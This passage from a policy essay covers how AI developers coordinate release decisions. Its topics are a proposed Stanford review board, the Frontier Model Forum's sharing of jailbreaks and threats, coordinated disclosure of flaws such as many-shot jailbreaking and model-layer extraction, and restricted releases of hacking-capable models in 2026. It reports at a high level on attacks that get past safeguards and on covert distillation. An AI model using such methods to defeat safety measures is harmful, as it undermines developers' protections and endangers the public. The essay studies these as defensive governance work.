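The board would have improved on the earlier norms for consultation, because outsiders would have advised on specific requests before the developer granted them. It could also have produced evidence of deference, which is otherwise hard to find. If the company's reviewer opposed a proposal, the board recommended it, and the company approved it while still disagreeing, the company would have deferred. But observers could confirm this only by reading the reviews, and the proposal left open whether these would be public. The group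 also expected discussion to change some developers' minds, which would be deliberation rather than deference.

The board's main weakness was its limited coverage. It could consider a model only if the developer volunteered, and the proposal expressly excluded releases to the general public. A developer that meant to publish its weights had no reason to invite proposals for research access first. The review was well timed for research access because it came before access was granted, but nothing would have stopped the developer from publishing the same model the next day.

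Because of these limits, the board would also have done more to correct excessive secrecy than to prevent reckless release. It might have persuaded Google to let outsiders study PaLM, but it could not have stopped an optimistic developer from giving a model to everyone. Preventing a single actor from releasing unsafe technology, a danger the post warned about, would therefore require a stronger remedy than the one it proposed.

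Like the American biosecurity board, the Stanford board could only have given advice. Professional norms can have more force than advice, even without a law. The Bulwark's *How AI Is Being Transformed by ‘Foundation Models’* describes how scientists working on the gene-editing method CRISPR agreed not to experiment on human embryos. Journals agreed not to publish work that broke the rule, and scientific bodies promised to exclude offenders from conferences. Even so, the Chinese scientist He Jiankui used CRISPR to produce genetically altered babies, and was later sentenced to prison. AI companies also don't need journals or conferences to release a model.

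### The companies' joint principles

On 2 June 2022, about two weeks after the Stanford post, Cohere, OpenAI and AI21 Labs, which all sold access to language models, published joint advice in *Best practices for deploying language models* (OpenAI, 2022). They recommended that developers publish and enforce rules against misuse, test their models and document the weaknesses, seek a wide range of views, and share what they learned about safety. Anthropic, Google and Microsoft provided supportive statements.

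The companies hoped the principles would be useful "regardless of release strategy", and did not say which models a developer should withhold or who should decide. Some of the advice, such as limiting how many requests a customer can make and watching for suspicious activity, works only while the model stays on the developer's servers. A company that published its weights could follow the advice on testing and documentation, but could not enforce the rules on misuse.

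Liang also contributed a statement, which welcomed the principles but added that the legitimacy of the process mattered as well as the result. On the CS224U Podcast later that month, Liang called the principles a first step with few details and said that not much had happened since. Liang wanted companies to commit to targets, such as not deploying a model that failed certain safety standards. The principles were easier to endorse than a target would have been, since a company could do so without changing its release plans.

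### Stable Diffusion and LLaMA

Two releases in the following ten months show how much influence a voluntary board could have had. In August 2022 Stability AI began releasing its image generator, Stable Diffusion. The company's *Stable Diffusion Launch Announcement* describes a first stage in which approved researchers could download the weights, with a public release to follow soon. ETCentric's *Stability AI Releases Stable Diffusion Text-to-Image Generator* puts the number of researchers at just over a thousand. The model could run on a consumer graphics card, so anyone with a copy could use it without the company's help.

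The board could have reviewed applications for that first stage if Stability AI had asked it to. But a thousand separate proposals would have needed at least 3,000 reviews, and the public release was only weeks away. Open Future's *Stable Diffusion text to image generator released under an open license* (2022) dates that release to 22 August. The public release was outside the board's remit, although it gave far more people access than the research stage had. The AI Incident Database records reports that the weights had already leaked on the online forum 4chan, and that people had used them to make pornographic fakes of celebrities.

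Meta's LLaMA, a family of language models announced in February 2023, fitted the proposal better. Meta considered researchers' applications for the weights case by case. About a week after the announcement, somebody posted the weights on 4chan, and they spread beyond Meta's control. A board could have assessed the applicants, but it could have learned little from a sound research plan about whether everyone on the team would keep the files private.

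Giving researchers copies of the weights creates a new unilateralist situation, because any one of them can publish the model for everyone. If each of 1,000 recipients independently had a one in a thousand chance of leaking it, the chance of at least one leak would be 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63%. These numbers are only illustrative, but careful selection seems to be a weak safeguard when many people hold copies. Liang and colleagues had noted that researchers could instead work with weights hosted in an environment the developer controlled. If a board had recommended this for LLaMA and Meta had agreed, it would have removed the risk of a leak by researchers, though some of them would have found their work harder.

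| Release | Could the board have advised on it? |
|---|---|
| Smaller OPT models, to everyone | No, because public releases were excluded |
| OPT-175B, to researchers on request | Yes, if Meta had taken part |
| Stable Diffusion, to approved researchers | Yes, if Stability AI had taken part, but only for a few weeks |
| Stable Diffusion, to everyone | No, because public releases were excluded |
| LLaMA, to researchers on request | Yes, if Meta had taken part, and it could have recommended hosted access |
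| LLaMA, on 4chan | No, because the person who posted it ignored Meta's terms |

### What became of the proposal

The board seems never to have been set up. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024), which Liang and Bommasani co-wrote, still described it as something Stanford had proposed. *External researcher access to closed foundation models* (Harrington and Vermeulen, August 2024) also treated it as a proposal. The board's proposers do not appear to have explained publicly why it went no further, so any account of the reasons is partly inference.

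The design left every decision to the developer, so the board's lack of authority is documented. The evidence on money and staff is less direct. Liang told the CS224U Podcast that the Stanford centre had no team for auditing companies' models, and that creating one was a matter of priorities and timing. He was discussing audits, but a review board would also have needed staff. Stanford HAI's *Percy Liang on the Center for Research on Foundation Models* reports that the centre was concentrating on benchmarks at the time. The centre later appointed an advisory board for its Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores companies on how much they disclose. That board could work without any company giving up control over access.

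Developers' unwillingness is a plausible reason, though no company is on record as refusing to join. By 2024 several ran their own access programmes, which let them choose the researchers. Harrington and Vermeulen studied six developers and found such programmes at OpenAI, Anthropic and Cohere, but not at Google, Inflection or Midjourney. OpenAI did not reply to unsuccessful applicants. Longpre and colleagues reported a strong impression that knowing OpenAI employees helped people get in, and warned that some companies might be unwilling to share the power to authorise researchers. But OpenAI extended its legal protections for safety researchers after seeing an early draft of their paper, so outsiders could influence a developer when they asked for less.

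Speed probably also mattered. Stability AI expanded access from approved researchers to the public within weeks, while the Stanford group still had to find members, set confidentiality rules and persuade competitors to take part. By the end of 2023, Stanford HAI listed Meta, Stability AI, Mistral and several others as developers that frequently released models openly, and a board for research access had little to offer anyone who could download the weights.

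The idea of a review board remained attractive for closed models. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) suggested that a body representing many interests could decide which researchers got access and how much, so that developers could not steer independent research by controlling access. Harrington and Vermeulen went further than the Stanford group and argued that developers should not have the final say. They noted that the UK's AI Safety Institute had been unable to examine some models before release, despite companies' voluntary commitments, and concluded that a legal duty might be necessary. Their template was the European Union's Digital Services Act, under which a large online platform can refuse a request for research data only if it does not have the data or if sharing it would seriously endanger security or confidential information.

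## Information sharing and flaw disclosure among frontier developers, 2023 to 2026

While the Stanford board remained a proposal, the leading companies built a channel for a different purpose. Since 2023 they have used it to warn one another about attacks on their models and about dangerous abilities. Researchers who find a flaw in a company's model have also begun to tell the company before the public, a long-standing practice for ordinary software. Both practices can better inform a developer's release decisions, but they leave those decisions to the developer.

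### The Frontier Model Forum

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry-funded non-profit, on 26 July 2023. Amazon and Meta joined later. All six are frontier developers, meaning they train models at or near the highest current level of capability. The four founders said the Forum would support safety research, identify good practice, and share knowledge with governments and academics (Anthropic, 2023). They also promised "trusted, secure mechanisms" for exchanging information about risks, modelled on how cybersecurity firms handle flaws. They did not propose to review one another's releases.

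Membership is open to organisations that develop and deploy frontier models, show a strong commitment to safety and take part in joint work. A company is more likely to confide in rivals that meet these criteria. But the criteria also tend to exclude the developers most inclined to release, and under the unilateralist's curse those developers determine whether a release happens. Mistral, Stability AI and Z.AI have all published open weights, and none of them was a member in May 2026.

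The Frontier Model Forum took 20 months from its founding to reach a working arrangement for sharing information. According to its *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*, all its members signed a voluntary agreement on 28 March 2025 to share three kinds of information. The Forum had spent the previous year working out with the members' experts and lawyers what the members could exchange and what legal protection they needed.

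The agreement covers vulnerabilities, such as jailbreaks, which are inputs that get past a model's safeguards. It also covers threats, meaning attempts to gain unauthorised access to a model or manipulate it, so a member can share what it knows about a particular attacker. Finally, it covers "capabilities of concern", which are abilities that could cause large-scale harm, for example by helping someone make a biological weapon or attack computer networks.

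News about capabilities of concern affects release decisions most. Suppose a company tests an unreleased model and finds that it gives real help with a dangerous pathogen. It tells the other five, which run similar tests on their own models. A month before launch, one of them discovers a danger it had missed, so it has a better estimate of the risk when it decides whether to release. An exchange like this could also expose a blind spot that several developers share.

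However, a company can report only the dangers it recognises. The developer with the most favourable estimate of its own model is least likely to think it has anything to tell the others. It may still learn of a danger from them, but only if they have found the same dangerous ability in their own models and choose to disclose it, which nothing obliges them to do.

### What the members have shared

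In February 2026 the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* reported that members had exchanged information of all three kinds, such as security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. The Forum had also used the agreement to write guidance on how models should respond to "dual-use" prompts (those with both legitimate and harmful purposes) in biology and hacking, and to build datasets for testing those responses.

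Some of these tools could help the wider field but would be dangerous to publish, so the Frontier Model Forum planned to share them privately. This is a rare case of competitors jointly deciding how widely to release something. But they made the material together to improve safety, and none of them has to give up a product to keep it private.

Three months later the Frontier Model Forum published a longer account, *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026). It called the first year's results promising and credited the exchange with "concrete safety and security improvements across member firms".

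Neither account gives the number of exchanges or an example of a member fixing a flaw or changing a launch because of a rival's warning. The Forum's page on the scheme, *FMF Information Sharing*, lists three public statements, all its own, and no independent assessment seems to have appeared. The claims are plausible, since collections of jailbreaks are easy to share and useful to the recipient. But outsiders cannot tell whether members exchange their most worrying findings or mainly those they lose little by revealing. Without exposing any secrets, the Forum could publish some figures, such as how many reports members sent each year and how long recipients took to act on them.

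The Frontier Model Forum justifies the secrecy by arguing that sharing depends on trust, and that companies will stop sharing if they fear a penalty, a lawsuit or a loss of competitive position. It therefore separates sharing, which is continuous and runs in all directions, from incident reporting. In incident reporting, a company formally notifies an authority after a specific event, usually because a law requires it. In slides for a 2026 workshop at NIST, the American standards institute, the Forum stated that it has no part in mandatory reporting. It also advises lawmakers to avoid rules under which joining a sharing scheme would accidentally trigger a duty to report.

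Aviation, which the Forum cites as a model, faces the same choice between candour and accountability, because people admit more when an admission cannot hurt them. But six companies could all know about a serious danger while the public and most governments do not, unless the danger also meets the legal definition of an incident. The Forum has said it wants to explore sharing information with governments, and its members have their own voluntary channels to the US government.

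The Forum also planned, in February 2026, to try voluntary sharing with non-members, starting with other frontier developers, and in May it was still working on this. Each new participant would extend the scheme's coverage but would also receive material that could cause harm if mishandled or misused. Members will probably start with companies similar to their own and leave until last, if they include them at all, the developers whose releases worry them most, even though a dangerous flaw in those developers' models would endanger everyone.

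### Nine permitted uses

The agreement restricts how members may use the information they receive. The Frontier Model Forum's May 2026 brief lists nine permitted uses. The last column of the table shows how each could affect a decision to release a model.

| Permitted use | What the recipient may do | Possible bearing on release |
|---|---|---|
| Threat detection and security | Profile attackers and recognise signs of an attack | Little |
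| Safe development of models | Create training data to close a known safety gap | Could make a model safer before release |
| Incident response | Prepare countermeasures in advance | Helps mainly after release |
| Model evaluations | Improve safety tests and simulated attacks | Could change a member's estimate of the danger |
| Safeguards | Strengthen defences against known attacks | Could make a model safer before release |
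| Safety research | Study safety and support independent testing | Could change a member's estimate of the danger |
| Safety guidance development | Inform internal policies and compliance procedures | Could change a member's own rules for release |
| Monitoring and detection systems | Detect misuse and unauthorised access | Helps mainly after release, on the developer's own servers |
| Vulnerability assessments | Find and fix flaws in its own systems | Could make a model safer before release |

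Every use on the list is something a company does internally. A member may use a rival's warning to test its model harder, train it differently or rewrite its launch policy, and any of these might lead it to hold a model back. But the list does not include voting on a release, asking another member to delay one, or even issuing a joint opinion. Competition law would be one obstacle to adding such uses.

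Most of the nine entries carry a limit such as "for safety and security purposes only", which protects the member that shares. If a company reveals that its next model has an alarming new ability, it also reveals roughly how far ahead it is, and a rival could use that to adjust its own plans. A written promise not to do so makes disclosure less risky. The promise is hard to check, though, because an engineer who has learned that something is possible cannot forget it when working on a commercial product.

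Shared information is still valuable when it could change a developer's estimate. In the standard example of the unilateralist's curse, five developers consider a release whose true value is −1. If better tests cut the standard deviation of each developer's errors from 1 to 0.7, each wrongly judges the release beneficial about 8% of the time instead of 16%, and the chance that at least one of them releases the model falls from 58% to about 33%. Shared tests can therefore reduce the risk substantially without any agreement about release, although a one-in-three chance of a harmful and irreversible release is still high.

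OpenAI was already a party to the agreement when it published the gpt-oss weights later in 2025. The agreement, as the Forum describes it, would not have required OpenAI to ask the other five parties.

### Sharing information about copying

The best-reported use of the channel concerns the copying of members' models. In distillation, a developer trains a "student" model on the answers of a stronger "teacher", giving the student much of the teacher's ability at a fraction of the cost. Companies distill their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. *Adversarial Distillation*, a February 2026 brief from the Frontier Model Forum, deals with outsiders who distill a developer's models covertly, often in breach of the developer's terms of use.

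On 6 April 2026 Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reported that the three companies had begun exchanging information through the Frontier Model Forum to detect attempts to copy their models. The article relied on unnamed people familiar with the matter and described the collaboration as rare. According to Bloomberg Law, the companies wanted to stop Chinese competitors from using the output of American models to gain an edge.

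The Forum presents copying as a safety problem. In *The AI Security Landscape*, its director, Meserole (2026), told a US congressional committee in June that the copy acquires the original model's abilities without its safeguards. If the copier then publishes the copy's weights, anyone can use those abilities without restriction. Meserole thought efforts to protect American infrastructure would fail unless the country also dealt with copying.

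This argument connects copying to the unilateralist's curse. A developer that keeps a model on its own servers relies on nobody else being able to offer the same abilities to everyone. Each successful copier becomes another actor who could do so. In the standard example, adding a second such actor raises the chance of a harmful release from 16% to 29%. Preventing copying therefore keeps the group small and makes one company's restraint more effective.

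The same measures also protect revenue. A competitor that can distil a leading model saves much of the cost of developing its own and can then undercut the original. This commercial motive does not refute the safety argument, but it helps explain why the three companies shared information. Each loses customers to copiers, and each probably sees only part of a campaign that targets several companies at once. All three gain from pooling what they see, and none has to give up anything it wants to do.

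An agreement to hold back a dangerous model would work very differently, because the member that complied would lose sales, perhaps to another member, while most of the benefits went to strangers. The record from the spring of 2026 suggests that sharing is easiest to sustain when the threat comes from outside the group and the remedy costs members little. It does not show that members share nothing else. They signed their sharing agreement a year before the reports about copying, and it covered jailbreaks from the start, which endanger the public as well as embarrass the companies.

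Even this exchange has had limited success. Meserole asked for clearer guidance on what competition and export law allow companies to share, especially about copying, which suggests that members were unsure what they could legally share. Martindale (2026) reported in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* that, by September, direct attempts at copying might be simple enough to stop, but copiers could also buy records of other people's conversations with a model. Developers cannot prevent that by monitoring their own servers, however well they cooperate.

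### How coordinated disclosure works

The Forum's members exchange information continuously, whereas coordinated disclosure is a procedure for a single flaw that anyone who finds one can start. The finder first confirms that the flaw is real, preferably with the developer's permission, and works out whose systems it affects. The finder then tells those developers privately and agrees with them to delay publication, commonly for 90 days, while they repair the flaw or make it harder to exploit. After the delay, the finder publishes so that users know what happened and other researchers can build on the work.

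A fixed delay before publication gives developers time to repair a flaw and a deadline for doing so. If the finder published at once, attackers could use the flaw before anyone had fixed it, and if the finder never published, a developer could ignore the report indefinitely while anyone who discovered the flaw independently could exploit it in secret. The best length for the delay depends on how hard the repair is and how soon someone else is likely to find the flaw, neither of which is known in advance.

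AI companies took the idea of flaw disclosure from the software industry. Anthropic's undated statement *Reporting structure for vulnerabilities* argues that developers need a process for telling one another about significant risks and any remedies they have found. It says that voluntary commitments arranged by the White House had underlined this need, and that Anthropic was trying out such a process with other laboratories. Anthropic acknowledged that nobody yet knew what good practice would look like.

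Two cases from 2024 illustrate the procedure. The first began with Anthropic's *Many-shot jailbreaking* (2024), which described a weakness in the safeguards of its own models and those of other companies. In the second, *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) showed that customers of some commercial models could recover a small part of the model by sending it ordinary requests. The dates in the second case come from the team's 2024 blog post of the same name.

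| Step | Safeguard weakness | Extraction of part of a model |
|---|---|---|
| Finder | Anthropic | Researchers at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and three universities |
| Private notice | Before publication, to competitors and academics | December 2023, to every service known to be vulnerable and several others |
| Delay | Not stated in the announcement | 90 days |
| Fix | Anthropic had some countermeasures in place and was working on more | Google changed its service, and OpenAI followed on 3 March 2024 |
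| Publication | 2 April 2024 | March 2024 |

### Anthropic's warning to its rivals

Anthropic published before anyone had fully solved the problem. One of its countermeasures had cut the attack's success rate from 61% to 2% in one test, but others had only delayed the failure. Anthropic gave four reasons for publishing. It expected wider knowledge of the attack to speed up a solution, and it had already briefed competitors and academics in confidence. It thought others would probably discover such a simple method soon. It also judged that current models were not yet capable of truly catastrophic harm, so it was better to work on such weaknesses now than later.

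The last two reasons resemble EleutherAI's case for publishing large models in 2021. Both are stronger for a simple flaw than for a large model, because a person can rediscover a simple flaw without special equipment, and developers need to know about it before they can repair it.

Anthropic was in a small unilateralist situation, because the weakness affected several companies and Anthropic could expose all of their users by publishing. Any of the people it had briefed could have done the same. The advance notice gave rivals time to prepare and a chance to object, which is more than the Brown University students gave OpenAI in 2019. This made Anthropic's decision better informed and less harmful to others. But it was not a joint decision, because Anthropic did not say that it needed the rivals' consent or that it would have waited if one of them had asked.

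The practice continued after the episode. When it announced its 2025 agreement, the Frontier Model Forum said it had already helped notify researchers at other member companies about several jailbreaks that Anthropic published and about OpenAI's reports on misuse of its models.

### The extraction of part of a commercial model

The researchers had the basic idea for the extraction attack in 2020 but realised only in October 2023 that it would work on commercial services. They demonstrated it in November and sent the private warnings in December. For less than $20, they recovered one complete layer of two older OpenAI models. They estimated that recovering the same layer of a newer model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, would cost under $2,000. A layer is one of the many stages through which a model processes text, so they had recovered only a small part of each model. But most specialists, including the researchers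 themselves, had thought attacks of this kind were impractical.

OpenAI gave permission before Carlini and colleagues extracted anything from its models, and it helped them confirm the results. One of its employees was also a coauthor. The team then deleted the data and published its findings, except for the exact size of the newer model's layers, which it withheld under its agreement with OpenAI.

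Withholding a few facts had failed for the bird flu papers of 2011, but it worked here because hardly anyone needed to know the size of OpenAI's model to defend against the attack. Other developers could protect themselves using the published method, and only OpenAI's competitors had much use for the model's size.

The changes at Google and OpenAI were a partial repair that made the attack much more expensive but not impossible. The agreement also could not bind everyone who might find the flaw. Carlini and colleagues note that another team discovered it too. If that team had published in January, the 90-day delay would have protected nobody. A finder who waits is therefore in the same position as a laboratory that withholds a model, because the least patient party determines the release date for everyone. The finder, however, has to wait only until the repair is ready.

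### Why agreement is easier about flaws than about releases

Nearly everyone involved in disclosing a flaw wants it fixed. The developer and its customers want a safer product, and the finder wants credit and a fix. They may disagree about how long to delay publication or how to word the paper, but only an attacker wants the flaw to remain. A dispute over releasing a model is different because one side wants the model to be public and the other does not, and no fix will satisfy both.

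A company can also fix a flaw in a hosted model for every customer by updating its own servers. With open weights, the developer can correct only the next version, and someone who wants to exploit the flaw will keep the old one. Companies that build products on those weights could still add their own protections, but otherwise a private warning helps only if it arrives before the release.

Suppose a tester finds, a month before a planned release of open weights, that the model can help people break into hospital computers. The tester tells the developer privately. The developer might retrain the model to refuse, even though others could later undo that training, or might decide that the benefits outweigh the danger and release it anyway. Coordinated disclosure has no rule for choosing between these responses. It governs when the public learns about a flaw and leaves the release decision to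 the developer. The tester could normally put more pressure on the developer by publishing the flaw after 90 days, but in this case publishing might only advertise the ability to people who want it.

### A common system for reporting flaws

The extraction team knew whom to warn and had colleagues at two of the companies. Most people who find a flaw have neither advantage. *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee, 2024) had already contrasted the improvised reporting of AI flaws with the established system for software. It proposed extending disclosure beyond security to other kinds of flaw, such as biased or harmful output.

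A workshop that year took up the problem, and the resulting 2025 paper called for standard report forms, disclosure programmes at AI companies and shared infrastructure for distributing reports. Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026) announced the launch of such infrastructure on 1 July 2026 in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One*. Their free system, FLARE-AI, lets anyone describe a flaw once and choose which developers, security bodies and public databases receive the report. They developed it with 49 experts from 32 organisations and consulted Anthropic and Google, among others.

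*FLARE-AI*, the accompanying paper, surveys 12 existing systems and finds that researchers often did not know what to report or where, and that organisations that received reports rarely passed them to others who needed them. An attack that works on one model will often work on another, so someone who finds one might want to warn a dozen organisations. Zhu and colleagues estimate that filling in the separate forms could take a day or more. Many people post jailbreaks on social media instead.

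FLARE-AI requires reporters to complete only six fields, but they can fill in up to about 30 if the case calls for it. One possible destination for a report is the CERT Coordination Center, a long-established body at Carnegie Mellon University that handles software vulnerabilities. According to the university's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*, experts there review each report and, if it warrants further action, arrange disclosure among all the affected companies. They can also issue public notices with a standard identification number. Anyone can inspect these notices, unlike the exchanges within the Forum.

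Another advantage of an independent coordinator over the Forum is that it can warn companies that are not members or that their rivals do not trust. In principle, the centre could alert a Chinese developer, a small start-up and Google to the same flaw on the same day.

Uptake was still low in the summer of 2026. At its launch, FLARE-AI was a demonstration that sent reports directly only to the few organisations that had agreed to accept them. For everyone else, it produced a file and a list of suggested recipients. Developers have good reason to join, since they would receive useful warnings without giving up any control. But more reports also mean more work, and a company that has received a warning cannot claim ignorance if it fails to act.

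### How close this comes to collective deliberation

Of the remedies Bostrom and colleagues propose, these practices most resemble collective deliberation, in which people pool data and reasoning. They also reduce the risk that a briefing amounts to a release, because a confidential exchange among six companies or a warning sent only to those who can fix a flaw spreads dangerous knowledge much less widely.

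The resemblance is closer for sharing data than for sharing reasoning. Members of the Forum tell one another about attacks, attackers and model capabilities. Nothing in its published accounts suggests that they argue over whether a particular model should be released or compare how much weight each gives to openness, profit and the risk of misuse. Members could still differ in those weights even if they shared all their facts.

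Suppose, in a variation on the standard example, that half of the variance in five developers' errors comes from seeing different evidence and half from differences in judgement that sharing evidence cannot remove. Without sharing, the chance that at least one developer releases a model with a true value of −1 is 58%. If they pool all their evidence but each still decides alone, the chance falls to about 37%. If they also hold a binding majority vote, it falls to about 2%, so most of the improvement in this example comes from the vote. The equal split is an assumption, and real companies share only some of what they know, so the actual benefit of sharing could be larger or smaller.

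Sharing could also help a developer that wants to raise its threshold for release. Reports on capabilities of concern would give it some idea of how many other members could release something similar, but would not cover developers outside the group.

Frontier developers now consult one another more regularly than at any time since 2019, but mostly about attacks and flaws. As far as outsiders can tell, they seldom discuss whether to release a model. No Forum member is publicly known to have withheld a model it wanted to release because other members objected. The closest thing to such deference is when someone who finds a flaw waits 90 days before publishing it. The Forum covers only six companies, while coordinated disclosure can in principle reach any developer but depends on finders and recipients who volunteer. When they work as intended, both practices do well on timing because a warning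 can arrive before a model is launched or a flaw is published, though the developer still decides how to respond.

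## Restricted releases of models with strong hacking ability, 2026

In early April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that had found thousands of zero-day vulnerabilities in important software. These are flaws that a program's maintainers don't yet know about and so haven't repaired. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, a post for Anthropic, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) call it the first model that could build sophisticated exploits (working attacks) from start to finish on its own.

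Anthropic did not release Mythos to the public. In *Claude Mythos*, Zvi Mowshowitz compares this with OpenAI's caution over GPT-2. He notes that the fear in 2019 was vague, whereas Mythos could have given anyone with a credit card ways to attack every major operating system and browser. Each company still decided for itself, though such a concrete danger might have pushed developers to decide together. The American government is the only outsider known to have overruled a company.

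### Who received Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic said in the model's system card, which describes its abilities and safety tests, that it did not make the model generally available because of the large increase in its capabilities. The company instead offered it for defensive work. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* names 11 launch partners: the technology companies Google, Microsoft, Apple and Amazon Web Services, the chipmakers NVIDIA and Broadcom, the security and networking firms CrowdStrike, Palo Alto Networks and Cisco, the bank JPMorganChase, and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also received access. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits to the work.

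Anthropic's own rules did not require this restriction. Its Responsible Scaling Policy sets out the safeguards it needs as its models become more dangerous, and Anthropic wrote in the system card that the decision did not stem from that policy. In *Anthropic is really pushing the frontier*, a LessWrong discussion, readers disagreed about what this statement implied. One reading was that the policy had failed to stop a dangerous release, and another was that the danger came from specific abilities rather than from an overly powerful general intelligence. On either reading, Anthropic followed its own judgement rather than deferring to others.

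Three of Anthropic's rivals in AI, Google, Microsoft and Amazon, could use the model. All three belong to the Frontier Model Forum. OpenAI was not among the launch partners. In its account, Anthropic does not mention giving partners a vote on who else may have access. The three also had a commercial role in the project, because participants could reach the model through their cloud services.

Anthropic consulted others before widening access. Its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) describes several weeks of work with partners, the security industry, software maintainers and the US government. On 2 June the company announced that it would add about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to the original 50 or so. Each new organisation had to meet Anthropic's security requirements. The partners used the model through hosted services, so none of them received a copy of the weights that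 they could leak, as someone had leaked LLaMA's in 2023.

Anthropic restricted the release to give defenders time to repair as much software as possible before other companies released similar models. It expected many companies to have such models within 6 to 12 months and thought they might release them without adequate safeguards. By June the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, but checking, reporting and repairing them took longer than finding them. The Council on Foreign Relations makes the same point in *Assessing Trump's Executive Order on AI Oversight*, especially about volunteer-run software and poorly funded infrastructure. Finding a flaw doesn't make software safer until someone repairs it, so the number found overstates what the delay had achieved.

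In *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, Saxe objects that the restriction kept the best tool from most defenders while attackers could download open models nearly as good. Anthropic partly accepted this, writing that hundreds of thousands of organisations would probably need the most advanced tools, far more than the roughly 200 it had given access.

### The American government's part

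In June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which called for a voluntary framework for government access to the most capable models. According to Latham & Watkins' *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework*, officials would have access to a model for up to 30 days before its developer gave it to other "trusted partners". Officials would therefore get access before even a limited release like Project Glasswing. Developers could also work with the government to choose the partners, and the National Security Agency would run a classified process to decide which models the framework covered.

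One contributor to the Atlantic Council's *Reading between the lines of Trump’s new executive order on AI* doubted that 30 days was long enough, because even the fastest rulemaking response had taken about 60 days. The order also gave officials no power to refuse a release. It expressly ruled out "a mandatory governmental licensing, pre-clearance, or permitting requirement", according to *AI Security Order Acknowledges Risks, But Stops Short of Regulating Industry*.

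The government had other powers, however. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls, which normally limit what companies may supply to foreigners, to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models. One was Claude Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview, which only vetted partners could use. The other was Claude Fable 5, a version for the public. Conner (2026) examines the episode in *The Many Open Questions*, an article on the legal site Lawfare.

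Accounts of the directive differ. The Brennan Center (2026), a legal institute in New York, calls it a ban on foreigners using Fable 5, while Anthropic described it as an order to suspend all access to both models. Both descriptions could be right if Anthropic had no quick way to tell which users were foreign, but this is a guess.

Anthropic had changed its position on public access shortly before. On 2 June it wrote that it did not have safeguards strong enough to offer Mythos-level abilities to everyone, and that it knew of no other developer that did. Ten days later the public version of Mythos 5 was already in use. Fasano and colleagues later found that simple techniques for getting past safeguards failed against protected Claude models. This gives some support for the launch, but Anthropic ran those tests itself.

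The withdrawal lasted until 1 July. Notices on the page for Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* show that the company first apologised to customers and promised to restore access as soon as possible, then announced that it had restored Mythos 5 for "a set of US organizations" after the government approved. Anthropic clearly wanted the models available and withdrew them against its own judgement, but it did so to obey a legal order. This was not deference, which requires that a developer be free to go ahead and choose not to. After the government lifted the controls, the choice was again Anthropic's, and it still limited the next version, Mythos 5.1, to a small set of vetted organisations.

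OpenAI's case is harder to classify. On 26 June, according to Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026), the company confirmed that GPT-5.6 would go first to a limited number of organisations that the federal government had vetted. OpenAI was under pressure from the administration, which suggests that it would have preferred a wider launch. No public order compelled the company, so its decision resembles deference in that it complied with a request even though its own view apparently differed. But two weeks earlier the same government had shut down a competitor's models, and OpenAI may have complied more to avoid the same treatment than out of respect for anyone's judgement of the risk.

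The administration reportedly finished its framework in early August but did not publish it. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the framework is voluntary in name only. Conner lists basic questions still open in October, including which models the framework covers and whether a participating developer may still share a model with foreign governments.

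Secrecy limits what other developers can learn from these decisions. A company unsure whether its model is too dangerous to release can't use the government's threshold as a guide without knowing what it is. Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* suggests keeping the hacking tests classified but publishing a rough measure of computing power or capability, so that developers would at least know whether their models were under review. Export rules for computer chips already use public measures such as processor speed.

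### Open models from Z.AI and Moonshot

In mid-August the Chinese developer Z.AI launched GLM-5.3, a model with strong hacking abilities, on its own servers and planned to publish the weights about two weeks later. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* attributes the delay to the risk of cyberattacks and reports that vetted partners evaluated the model in the meantime. A researcher at Concordia AI knew of no earlier case of a Chinese laboratory publicly citing safety as its reason for delaying an open release (quoted in ChinaTechNews, *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence*, 2026).

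Z.AI said it screened risky requests, monitored the model's work and trained the model to refuse malicious tasks. Only the training still protects the model once people download it. Fasano and colleagues used simple techniques to get past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time in simulated tests. Anthropic has a commercial interest in showing that a free competitor is dangerous, but the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) had also rated GLM-5.3 the most capable open model at hacking, twelve days before Anthropic's post.

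More than a month after Z.AI published the weights, nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to the model. Blanco (2026) reports in *GLM-5.3* that the AI researcher Nathan Lambert saw this as weakening the case for banning open models. This evidence is relevant but weak, because a month is a short time and attackers rarely announce which tools they used.

Moonshot, a company in Beijing, also offered its models on its own servers before publishing the weights. It launched Kimi K3 on 16 July and planned to release the weights by 27 July. CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested the model in the interval and published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) on 23 July. In a simulated attack on a company network, K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps, against 28.5 for the best American models. It finished the whole attack in one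 of ten attempts, and its safeguards did not stop it from trying. The tests gave a useful outside review before an irreversible release, but the institutes had no authority to delay that release if the results had been worse.

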